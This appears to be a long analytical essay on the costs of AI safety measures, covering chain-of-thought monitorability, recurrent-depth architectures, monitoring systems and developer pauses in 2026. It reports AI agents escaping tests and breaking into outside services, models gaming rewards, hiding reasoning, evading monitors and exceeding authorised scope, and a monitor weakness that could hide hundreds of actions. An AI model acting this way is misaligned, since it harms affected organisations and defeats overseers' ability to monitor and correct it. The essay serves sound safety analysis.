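On a milder reading, these incidents were early mistakes with a new kind of model, and the companies found, disclosed and began to fix them before they did serious harm. Redwood accepts much of this. It thinks the affected models are not capable enough for their misalignment to cause a catastrophe directly, and it welcomes both companies' openness, which made a review possible. OpenAI's detector may well prevent a repeat at OpenAI.

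Anthropic's record is harder to excuse, because the first known error in Opus 4.6 gave it a reason to check everything else, and a larger error was affecting the same model. Fixing the code also doesn't necessarily fix later models. Anthropic trains new models partly on transcripts from earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Later models could learn to omit it too, even if Anthropic never shows a grader the reasoning again.

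A model's reasoning might become uninformative even if its developer never grades it. Models sometimes apply what they learn about final answers to their reasoning, so training a model to give acceptable answers can also make its reasoning look acceptable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research guesses that Anthropic's models reveal much less of their thinking than OpenAI's, and that accidental grading is not the main cause. He suspects this kind of spillover from answers to reasoning, partly because Claude sometimes does its thinking in the answer, where training does grade it. If he is right, preventing accidental grading, which Redwood estimates would take a couple of person-weeks, would not fix the main cause.

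## Recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra and the cost of keeping reasoning readable

Even a developer that never grades a model's written reasoning can make it less informative by building a model that needs to write down less of its thinking. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and several other organisations asked developers to consider this risk when they design models. In September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which reportedly does more computing before it writes each piece of text, and disclosed that its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Developers give up almost nothing by keeping reasoning readable while there is no better way to build a reasoning model, but they give up much more once another design offers the same ability with less writing.

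### Why hard tasks leave a written trace

Most language models are transformers, which have a stack of layers that each transform the numbers they receive and pass the result to the next. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* puts the number of layers in a frontier model at around 100. After the last layer, the model writes one token and starts again at the first layer, with that token added to its input. A result from a late layer can get back to an early one only as text. If a calculation takes 500 consecutive steps and each layer can do one, a 100-layer model needs at least five passes and must write something down between them.

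In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude from this that a transformer can't do sufficiently hard tasks without writing out some of its reasoning. On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning only out of habit, which training could remove. Even on hard tasks, the harmful part of the reasoning might stay in the model's activations while the written part looks innocent. Some dangerous actions may also require little reasoning.

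The paper recommends that developers measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards and use them when deciding what to train and release. For example, a developer might weigh whether to use an architecture whose reasoning nobody can monitor, and explain the decision in the system card if it releases the model. The request is mild, and Korbak and colleagues even accept that a small loss of monitorability could be worthwhile if it made a model much better aligned. They also wrote as individuals, so the paper didn't commit their employers to anything.

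Developers introduced the written chain of thought because it made models more capable, as Astral Codex Ten points out, and the safety benefit was a coincidence. Readable reasoning therefore started with a negative capability tax. Process supervision also had a negative tax in OpenAI's 2023 experiment, but it lost its advantage once outcome rewards improved.

### The monitorability tax

In December 2025, OpenAI studied what a developer would have to give up to make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. A larger model does more computation per token, so more of its reasoning can happen in its activations. A smaller model that writes out more of its reasoning might match the larger model's ability and give a monitor more to read. The researchers tested this in four steps.

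1. They trained a family of models whose pretraining computing ranged over a factor of 100.
2. They gave every model reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks.
3. They ran each model at several levels of reasoning effort, which controls how long it thinks, and measured its ability on science questions, competition mathematics and programming problems.
4. They compared the monitorability of models that had reached the same ability.

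To measure monitorability, they used 13 evaluations of three kinds. Some add something to the prompt, such as a hint, and test whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning that it changed the answer. Others use problems with only a few valid solutions and ask the monitor which one the model followed. The rest ask the monitor to predict a property that researchers can check, such as whether the model cheated. The basic score is:

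*monitorability = share of real cases that the monitor recognises × share of other cases that it correctly clears*

A monitor that recognises 90% of cheating and clears 80% of honest work scores 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work.

OpenAI found that a developer could often replace a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller model at higher effort and get similar capability with better monitorability. The smaller model uses more compute to answer each question. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability tax" for both the extra compute and the capability that compute would have produced elsewhere.

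A hypothetical example shows how the tax in compute relates to the tax in ability. A large model uses 10 units of compute per token and solves a problem in 1,000 tokens, or 10,000 units. A small model uses two units per token but needs 8,000 tokens, or 16,000 units, so the tax in compute is 60%. With the same 16,000 units, the large model could write 1,600 tokens and would do somewhat better than the small one. That difference in performance is the tax in ability. OpenAI describes the loss of ability as small and the gain in monitorability as large.

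Waiting time may matter more to customers than either. A model writes its tokens one after another, so if the small model in the example writes twice as fast, its answer still takes four times as long. OpenAI left waiting time out of the comparison. It also trained each model only once, so chance may explain why the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend. The ability tests resembled the training tasks, so the trade-off could be worse for other kinds of work.

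A developer can lower the capability tax by incurring it only where it matters. When the researchers asked a model follow-up questions about an answer it had just given, its reasoning about those questions was often more informative to a monitor than its original reasoning. These results are preliminary. The developer needs the extra computing only when it asks follow-up questions, which fits Gooen's suggestion to concentrate spending on the riskiest actions.

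*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) found only a weak and inconsistent relationship between capability and monitorability in small models, so developers may not make models easier to monitor simply by making them more capable. Monitorability in mathematics rose with ability in a model with 1.5 billion parameters but fell in Qwen3-4B. Training the smaller model to follow instructions made it highly monitorable but substantially worse at its tasks.

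### How recurrent depth works

In the week of Astra's release, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had improved the model with a technique that leaves less of its thinking visible. The technique, recurrent depth, runs a block of the model's layers several times before the model writes the next token. Models that use it are also called looped transformers.

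If a model has 100 layers and the middle 40 run four times, information passes through 60 + 4 × 40 = 220 layers between one token and the next. The model can then finish a 200-step calculation without writing any text, whereas it would have to write something halfway if each layer ran only once. Between repetitions, the intermediate result is a list of thousands of numbers that people can't yet read reliably. Researchers call this "neuralese".

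Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that looped transformers can still write a chain of thought. Repeating layers adds calculation before each token, just as extra layers would, so the model may need fewer tokens to reach the answer. He adds that moving to a larger ordinary model has the same effect. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future*, incorrectly describes looped transformers as if they wrote only the final answer.

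An ordinary model's depth is fixed, and a deeper model is slower and more expensive to train. But a developer could train a looped model with few repetitions and then run it with more, perhaps after a little fine-tuning. The developer could thus add hidden computation after training, when doing so costs much less.

### How much recurrence saves

Kahn reports that looped transformers have matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing. He names no studies, so it is unclear what the researchers compared and whether the figure applies to large models. According to *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, The Information likened OpenAI's approach to a 2025 design by Geiping and colleagues. The title of their paper, *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, refers to using more computing on each answer, whereas Kahn's figure is about using less.

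Repeating layers doesn't reduce computation by itself. Twenty layers that run twice do as much calculation as 40 layers that run once, but they need only half the parameters, which saves memory. A looped model can save computation if the repetitions make it good enough to replace a larger model, or if it writes less. For example, a model that does twice as much calculation per token but needs only a fifth as many tokens uses 2 × 0.2 = 40% of the original computation. The whole saving in this example comes from writing less reasoning, so a developer who kept the full text would lose it.

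A developer that rejected recurrence to keep its model's reasoning readable would have to make up for the saving with extra computing:

*capability tax = 1 ÷ (1 − saving) − 1*

Kahn's range of savings, 50% to 90%, implies a tax of 100% to 900%. In that range, a company that spends $5 billion a year running looped models would have to spend at least another $5 billion a year to match them with ordinary ones. By comparison, Anthropic's first classifiers added about 24% to inference compute, and Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be too much in a competitive market. Astra may have saved OpenAI far less than 50%, though.

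Lower computing costs are one commercial attraction of recurrent depth, and Kahn notes that businesses were complaining about the price of frontier models. Kahn also notes that hiding part of the reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on it. Customers lose little, since developers already had reasons to show them summaries instead of the full chain of thought. Much of the benefit of readable reasoning goes to people outside the company, who are safer if a monitor catches a dangerous plan. The company benefits too, but a partly informative chain of thought provides some of that benefit, and the company pays for computing with every request.

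### What OpenAI disclosed about Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before it. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. It sometimes evaded monitoring when researchers instructed it to. They found no sign that it hid messages in ordinary-looking text, which suggests the problem may be mostly limited to tasks that take little reasoning.

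The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card, which calls the decrease "substantial". A model that writes less gives a monitor less to read, but output length alone doesn't seem to explain the decrease, because Astra's monitorability was significantly lower than Sol's at most output lengths.

OpenAI also reported that Astra was better aligned. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. That comparison is hard to interpret if the flags depended partly on the models' reasoning, because Astra's is harder to monitor. Suppose two models each misbehave 100 times, and a monitor catches 90 cases in the more readable one and 45 in the other. The second model gets half as many flags although it behaves no better. OpenAI has other evidence, including tests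 of whether Astra stays within its authorised scope, so the improvement may well be real.

OpenAI followed some of the 2025 paper's recommendations: it measured monitorability, published an unfavourable result and added more monitoring. It also released the model. Measuring and publishing were small sacrifices compared with giving up a more capable or efficient design, so OpenAI's conduct is consistent with adopting the easy recommendations and declining the hard one. *Astra is hard to monitor* calls the company's statements excellent but objects that they seem to play down how much monitorability was lost.

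### The argument over architecture

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2025 paper, called the reporting on Astra "confused", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks*. He did not deny that OpenAI had used recurrent depth. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues insisted they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Pachocki expected monitoring to get harder for reasons unrelated to such changes in architecture, and said strengthening it was a core goal of OpenAI's research.

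Critics remained worried. Ryan Greenblatt wrote that this might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, thought that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. The 2025 paper had not set such a red line, but it listed hidden reasoning in new architectures among the main threats to monitorability. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, pointed to a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. Investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

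Several critics worried more about the example Astra set than about Astra itself. If recurrence makes models cheaper, OpenAI's restraint puts it at a disadvantage to any competitor that uses more recurrence. Other techniques could have a similar effect. Kahn describes one, Prefix Sliding, that saves computing by discarding many intermediate reasoning tokens.

### What the November 2026 study found

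Two months after the release, OpenAI published evidence on what makes reasoning harder to monitor. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Pachocki and 14 co-authors, uses two indirect measures: how well a model performs without written reasoning, and controllability, meaning how well it can shape its reasoning on request. A model that can do a hard task without writing out its reasoning doesn't need to reveal how it did the task, and a model with high controllability could leave things out of the reasoning it writes.

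| Part of development | Reported effect |
| --- | --- |
| Pretraining that gives lower perplexity | More ability without written reasoning |
| Some changes of architecture | More ability without written reasoning |
| Reinforcement learning | Can increase control over the reasoning |
| Training on text from other models | Can increase control over the reasoning |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A perplexity of eight means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Larger models with more training data usually have lower perplexity.

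The results support Pachocki's claim that monitoring would get harder even without recurrence, because better pretraining also lets models do more reasoning without writing it down. They also support the critics' claim that architecture can add to the problem. Measuring how much each contributed to Astra's decline in monitorability would require comparing two models that differ only in recurrence.

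The effect of reinforcement learning is less clear. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that controllability fell by more than a factor of ten while a small open model learned mathematics through reinforcement learning. In December 2025, it had found that monitorability rose early in two large training runs and then changed little. The November study shows that reinforcement learning can also raise controllability, so the effect probably depends on the tasks and the model.

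Neither measure shows that a model will hide anything. Inc. Russia reports that in some tests, models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors. But Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. To prevent this entirely, a developer would have to give up recurrence and some of the benefit of better pretraining, so the capability tax for keeping reasoning fully readable would rise with each generation.

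The next model was consistent with that forecast. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the AI commentator Zvi relays OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors of its reasoning in some tests. He expects such monitoring to lose most of its value where it matters and sees no plan to stop the decline. But he accepts that, for now, monitors that see both reasoning and actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage.

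### Training that restores monitorability

Research might reduce the tax. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, present a further stage of training that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its answer. The reward uses mutual information:

*information = uncertainty about the answer before reading the reasoning − uncertainty afterwards*

Reasoning that narrows four answers that seemed equally likely to one provides two bits of information, and narrowing them to two provides one bit. The reward is for the reasoning itself, which breaks a strict version of the rule against grading reasoning. But the reward doesn't use a monitor that looks for misbehaviour, so the model has no direct incentive to hide its plans from one.

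*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports tests of the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative through other training. That training had compressed the reasoning, taught a model to get past a monitor, or used artificial documents. Monitorability improved in every case. The compression test is the most relevant to cost, because shorter reasoning costs less to run. On three sets of questions, most of the models regained a larger share of the lost monitorability than they gave up of the saved tokens. Equal shares would have meant no progress.

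The result weakens the idea that low-compute reasoning must be uninformative, but it may not apply to Astra. Bakker and Anwar recovered information that a model had stopped writing down. They did not test a model with recurrent depth, which may rely less on written reasoning.

### Calls for a common standard

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, replied to Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Kahn reports that Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability, which he thought would need careful technical specifications and political will. A few days later, in *An Alien Mind* (2026), Pachocki called for stronger safeguards and international coordination.

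Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* supplies part of such a specification. Redwood wants companies to disclose how much unreadable reasoning their architectures allow. The paper's measure adapts an idea from researchers at Google DeepMind and approximates how many sequential steps a model can take without putting anything into words. In the simplified example above, counting layers would give 100 for the ordinary model and 220 for the looped one.

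Disclosure would take almost no computing, but it might reveal something about a company's design to competitors. A limit on hidden depth would go further. If it applied to every developer, then, like a shared rule on watermarks, it would keep any of them from losing customers to a rival that used more recurrence. But a limit could also rule out deep models that use no recurrence, and better pretraining could still fit more ability into the same number of layers.

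Outsiders can't easily tell how many companies have adopted recurrence, because developers rarely publish the architecture of their best models. The public learned about Astra's architecture from a news report. The idea is still available to any competitor. Raschka has since published a longer explanation of the technique and recent research on it, and his earlier comparison included Nanbeige 4.2, another language model that repeats its layers.

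OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors in November 2026. Zvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research will have six people working inside OpenAI for four months. They will test, among other claims, whether a monitor could detect the reasoning behind an attempt to subvert safeguards. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

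Some of the pressure to keep reasoning readable came from OpenAI's own staff. Around the start of October, the company dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, all co-authors of the 2025 paper. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* reports that they had been raising concerns about the change in architecture. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, an outside evaluator, although talking to METR was his job. OpenAI told Balesni that he had spoken too much with outside safety organisations. It told Wang that she had accessed an executive's email, which she said she had opened by mistake and reported within minutes. OpenAI maintains that all three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals were unrelated to their safety concerns.

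It isn't clear from the public accounts who is right. But Shlegeris hopes that a few concerned employees can get safety measures adopted, which requires them to be willing to object, and colleagues who believe the researchers' account may be less willing.

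## Pauses, withheld models and costly monitoring in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in 2026, a few months after Anthropic withdrew a promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind. Stopping the training of a new model has one of the highest safety taxes of any safety measure, because it delays the model and gives rivals time to catch up. If developers adopted only methods with a low safety tax, they would not do this voluntarily.

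### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat and needs safeguards even during development. Severe harm means death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

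OpenAI also writes in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer.

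OpenAI's reason is that a careless rival limits how much harm OpenAI's safeguards can prevent. Suppose 100 people want to use OpenAI's model to build a weapon, and the safeguards stop 90 of them. If 80 of those 90 can switch to an equally capable model without safeguards, OpenAI's safeguards prevent only 10 attempts, but they still use as much computing and lose OpenAI as many customers.

This reasoning fits misuse much better than accidents, but the clause doesn't distinguish between them. A rival's careless release doesn't make OpenAI's own agents any less likely to break into somebody's computers, so the safeguards that contain those agents are needed as much as before. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when the framework appeared. Staying more protective than the rival is also a low standard if the rival has hardly any protection, which leaves OpenAI's own judgement of the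 overall risk as the main limit.

The central promise in Anthropic's earlier policy did not depend on rivals in this way. PC Gamer quotes Anthropic's original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its progress outstripped its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes this as a commitment to pause both development and deployment.

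Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". An appendix lists what Anthropic will do in three situations.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
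| --- | --- |
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no rival will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that all rivals with such models have contained the risk | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay as needed to do so |
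| A rival has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The table leaves out the situation the race models predict is most dangerous, a close race against a rival whose safety is poor or unknown. Anthropic does not promise to delay in that situation. OpenAI's framework keeps the safeguards in place until OpenAI has confirmed that a rival released a dangerous system without them.

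The third commitment is unusually close to the argument for voluntary adoption, because it makes Anthropic's effort depend on how much of a burden a safety measure is. Research that reduces this burden could therefore bring a measure within the commitment. But the commitment can help a measure spread only after a competitor has adopted it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still included an appendix on competitors in July 2026.

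### Why Anthropic dropped its promise

Anthropic's main reason was that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic acknowledges in the policy that this had not yet happened. An executive told TIME, as quoted by Semafor, that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also cited the lack of effective regulation.

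In the post announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) reports that it could introduce its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons on its own and at "reasonable costs" to the company. It expected the next levels of protection to be much harder to introduce, and perhaps impossible without collective action. Its example is a security standard meant to keep the most capable governments from stealing a model. The research organisation RAND considers that standard currently impossible to meet and thinks meeting it would probably require help from national security agencies.

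Anthropic had also hoped that a model crossing a danger threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act. In practice, its tests could no longer show that biological risk was low, but they did not show that it was high. A laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic took precautions itself but could not make a strong case that others should too.

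Under the new policy, Anthropic will keep the affordable protections whatever its rivals do, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. The open-ended promise to stop, whose cost nobody could estimate, became conditional. This is good evidence for a weak version of the argument about cost, that a company is more willing to bind itself to a safety measure once it knows it can afford it.

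Critics saw a broken commitment. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi writes that many outsiders now expected Anthropic to make some effort on safety, but not enough to interfere much with its business plans. Anthropic says in its announcement that it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that compliance was easy, but that this would have defeated the purpose. That is a fair point about honesty, but it doesn't answer the complaint that the promise was meant to restrain Anthropic under competitive pressure and gave way to that pressure.

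### What the companies stopped

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face and other services. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had also gained access to real computer systems during evaluations. Both companies paused part of their work in response. Some of Anthropic's pauses affected training environments, which are sets of tasks that a model practises on, with tools and a way of scoring.

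| Developer | What it stopped | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |
| Anthropic | Tests of unreleased models' hacking abilities | Internal tests briefly; outside tests until new rules were in place, by 31 August |
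| Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, with some still closed on 31 August |

The first two pauses overlapped with a separate decision to slow work on GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a frontier developer committed to slowing work on one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. Astra was not involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

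These pauses were partial. Fortune (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued in August while the largest run was on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company reviewed each kind of work separately and let it resume once it met new security requirements. Safety and alignment research had priority in the move to the more secure systems. By 1 September, only some smaller experimental runs were still waiting, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). OpenAI released Astra two days later.

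The 2025 framework, as written, had required more than this. OpenAI had to halt further development of a model with Critical capability until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but on 18 August it still described a revision as future work. It was defining the stricter requirements during the same weeks it was preparing Astra for release. OpenAI may have chosen good requirements, but a company with a finished model and waiting customers is poorly placed to decide how much safety is enough.

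The September pause followed a new incident, in which a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and resumed training. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the new rules bar internet access. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data-compression tool that much of the web uses, so the pause also benefited people outside OpenAI.

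OpenAI also withheld a finished model. In late September, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the company had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI has since moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the pauses cost

Neither company has given a figure for the cost of its pauses, though OpenAI writes of "great cost and delays" to its frontier research. As a rough example, if a new model would add $2 billion a year to a company's revenue, a two-week delay would postpone about $77 million. The loss is larger if customers sign long contracts with a rival in the meantime, and smaller if the rival has paused too. The computing power meant for training the model isn't necessarily wasted, since the company can use much of it for other work.

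Measured by delay, the tax from the pauses was substantial but not enormous. They lasted days or weeks, and the companies continued other work. Yudkowsky estimates that a careful project needs a far longer delay. The events of 2026 show that leading developers will voluntarily accept a short delay, but not that they would accept one of six months.

Anthropic made some of its largest sacrifices before the incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes about 150 product engineers moving to security, reliability and privacy work alongside the pauses. But Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the start of this effort to early April, more than three months before the company disclosed its own incidents. Some researchers also moved from training to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped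 developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old job, and most had returned by early summer.

If an engineer costs $500,000 a year (an invented but plausible figure), three months of work by 150 engineers costs about $19 million. The features they would have built may have been worth much more. In Leike's terms, this was a development tax and a delay to products, with no loss of ability in any model.

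In April, Anthropic also froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It had been producing environments faster than it could check them, and some had exposed the models' reasoning to graders. During the freeze, it flagged over 10% of the environments in use for faults, such as rewards a model could win by cheating, and readmitted them only after repairs. In February, it had discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview because the model was learning to game its rewards.

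### The price of monitoring agents

The monitoring system that OpenAI introduced adds to the company's computing costs for as long as it runs, whereas a pause is temporary. The system works in four steps.

1. Small classifiers read the model's activations at every token it writes.
2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing and look at the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the sequence of events.
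3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system brings something concerning to light. The most serious alerts go to the safety, security and research teams at once.
4. If the teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the agent.

So a dangerous agent might keep working for about an hour after the system first detects it, which is a long time for software that can attack other computers. The system's external version can also stop suspicious activity automatically.

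OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it covers, although the figure varies a great deal between kinds of work. Anthropic's first practical classifiers needed a similar amount. OpenAI's estimate doesn't apply to everything it runs. If the monitored work were half of all inference, monitoring would add 10% to the total.

The design resembles the cascade that greatly reduced the computing needed for Anthropic's classifiers, so research might reduce this overhead too. If the first stage uses almost no computing and the investigators use twice as much as the work they examine, an overhead of 20% would mean that they examine a tenth of the work. Halving false alarms could cut the overhead by nearly half. But an investigator that follows an agent through a long task will probably always need more computing than a classifier that judges a single answer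 about weapons.

The 20% figure is for training and evaluation, where no customer compares prices. OpenAI also monitors all tool use by Astra outside the company, which it says comes "with significant compute cost", but it gives no number. The monitoring also has a commercial cost because it sometimes interrupts legitimate work. Users of ChatGPT or the coding tool Codex may have to review an action before the agent continues, while for API customers the task stops. OpenAI expected more disruption at launch than it ultimately intends.

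OpenAI fully adopted an expensive safety method across the intended uses of its best model before anyone had made the method cheap. A company with the strongest model can afford this more easily than a rival that has to compete on price. Customers also get part of the benefit, since an agent that oversteps its instructions may damage their files.

The amount of protection this spending bought is less certain. The monitor relies partly on the model's written reasoning, and Astra's is less informative than its predecessor's. In a pilot review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

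### Why they paid

The cost of these measures didn't fall in the summer of 2026. What changed was the companies' estimate of the danger. Suppose a developer believes that its agents have a 1% chance each year of causing a breach that would cost it $2 billion. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth $10 million a year to the developer. After a real breach it raises its estimate to 30%, and the same safeguard is worth $300 million. If the safeguard costs $100 million a year, the developer rejects it before the breach and adopts it afterwards, with no improvement in the technology. (These figures are invented.)

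Self-protection explains much of this. Anthropic writes that it must guard against its own models hacking out of its systems, and against attackers using its models or other companies' models to break in. Its April effort included reducing the number of accounts with access to model weights, which are among its most valuable property. Even a company with no concern for outsiders would want to keep its agents from escaping and its models from being stolen.

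Liability may have added to the pressure, though neither company gives it as a reason. Most harm from AI is hard to trace to one developer, but here the victims were identifiable companies with lawyers. By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity connected with its agents. When victims know whom to sue, the developer's own loss from an accident, as used in the adoption condition, moves closer to society's loss.

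The companies also faced a real threat of regulation. An article about Astra's new controls, republished by Rep. Lieu's office, also explains what a proposed AI Kill Switch Act would do. OpenAI voluntarily told the White House that it planned to delay Astra. But it had stopped the riskiest work immediately after the attack on Hugging Face, when it had a plain practical reason to do so. Politics explains the companies' later announcements better than it explains these first steps.

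A visible precaution can serve both safety and a company's reputation, so it is hard to tell which motive led to it. In February, months before the incidents, Anthropic discarded three days of training although it had no scandal to respond to. This suggests that at least some people at the company will give up progress to correct a model's behaviour. However, three days is a small loss, and the company also had a commercial reason to act, because a model that games its rewards is a worse product.

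Pressure from employees may have mattered too. In late July, more than 1,200 people at leading AI companies signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". A company that needs these people has a commercial reason to take their worries seriously, as in Shlegeris's example of valuable staff who threaten to leave.

The companies probably acted mainly because a danger to themselves had become concrete, with concern for safety affecting how far they went. The delay of Astra and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra are the best evidence of a motive beyond self-protection, because both decisions resulted from tests, before either model had caused a public disaster. But both came within three months of the attack on Hugging Face, when another failure would have been especially damaging. Clearer evidence would be a company withholding a profitable model, in a year without a major incident, because of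 a danger almost entirely to outsiders.

### What Anthropic did alone and what it wants from others

An open letter from employees at the world's biggest AI companies asks the US government to support an international effort to build tools for pacing the development of automated AI research. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) explains that these tools would make it possible to slow down if that ever becomes necessary. This request is less drastic than the title of 6abc's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) suggests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Their endorsements commit them to very little until the tools exist.

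Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that they both stop. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the Hugging Face attack had forced the company to pause its training. He later said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

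The comparison is only partly right, because in a true prisoner's dilemma nobody would pause alone, and both companies did. The danger from their own agents was probably large enough to briefly outweigh the advantage of continuing. As each company repaired its systems, that danger fell while the advantage remained, which would explain why the pauses were short. A longer pause to give alignment research time to catch up would benefit everyone, but the company that paused would bear most of the burden.

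In its August post, Anthropic similarly distinguishes pacing within a company, which means putting safety before speed when they conflict, from pacing across the industry, which requires government and companies to coordinate in a way that others can verify. The closed training environments, the April freeze and the reassigned engineers are examples of pacing within a company. Anthropic says the world would benefit from a lawful and effective mechanism for industry-wide pacing as soon as possible.

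In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed three steps in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*: outside evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Embedded evaluators take up staff time and may publish unwelcome findings, but they don't by themselves delay a model. A company could lose its position in the race by taking either of the other two steps, and Amodei wants everybody to take those together.

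That division is reasonable if a pause by one company would hand the lead to a less careful one. It is also convenient, because it lets a company sincerely support a slowdown while continuing at full speed. It is hard to tell from outside whether principle or convenience is guiding a company until a coordination mechanism exists and the company has to decide whether to obey it. Anthropic has reason to want such a mechanism soon. In its later assessment of the incidents, it admits that its pre-release checks had not warned it of misalignment this severe, and writes that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities advance.

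### Shareholders and auditors

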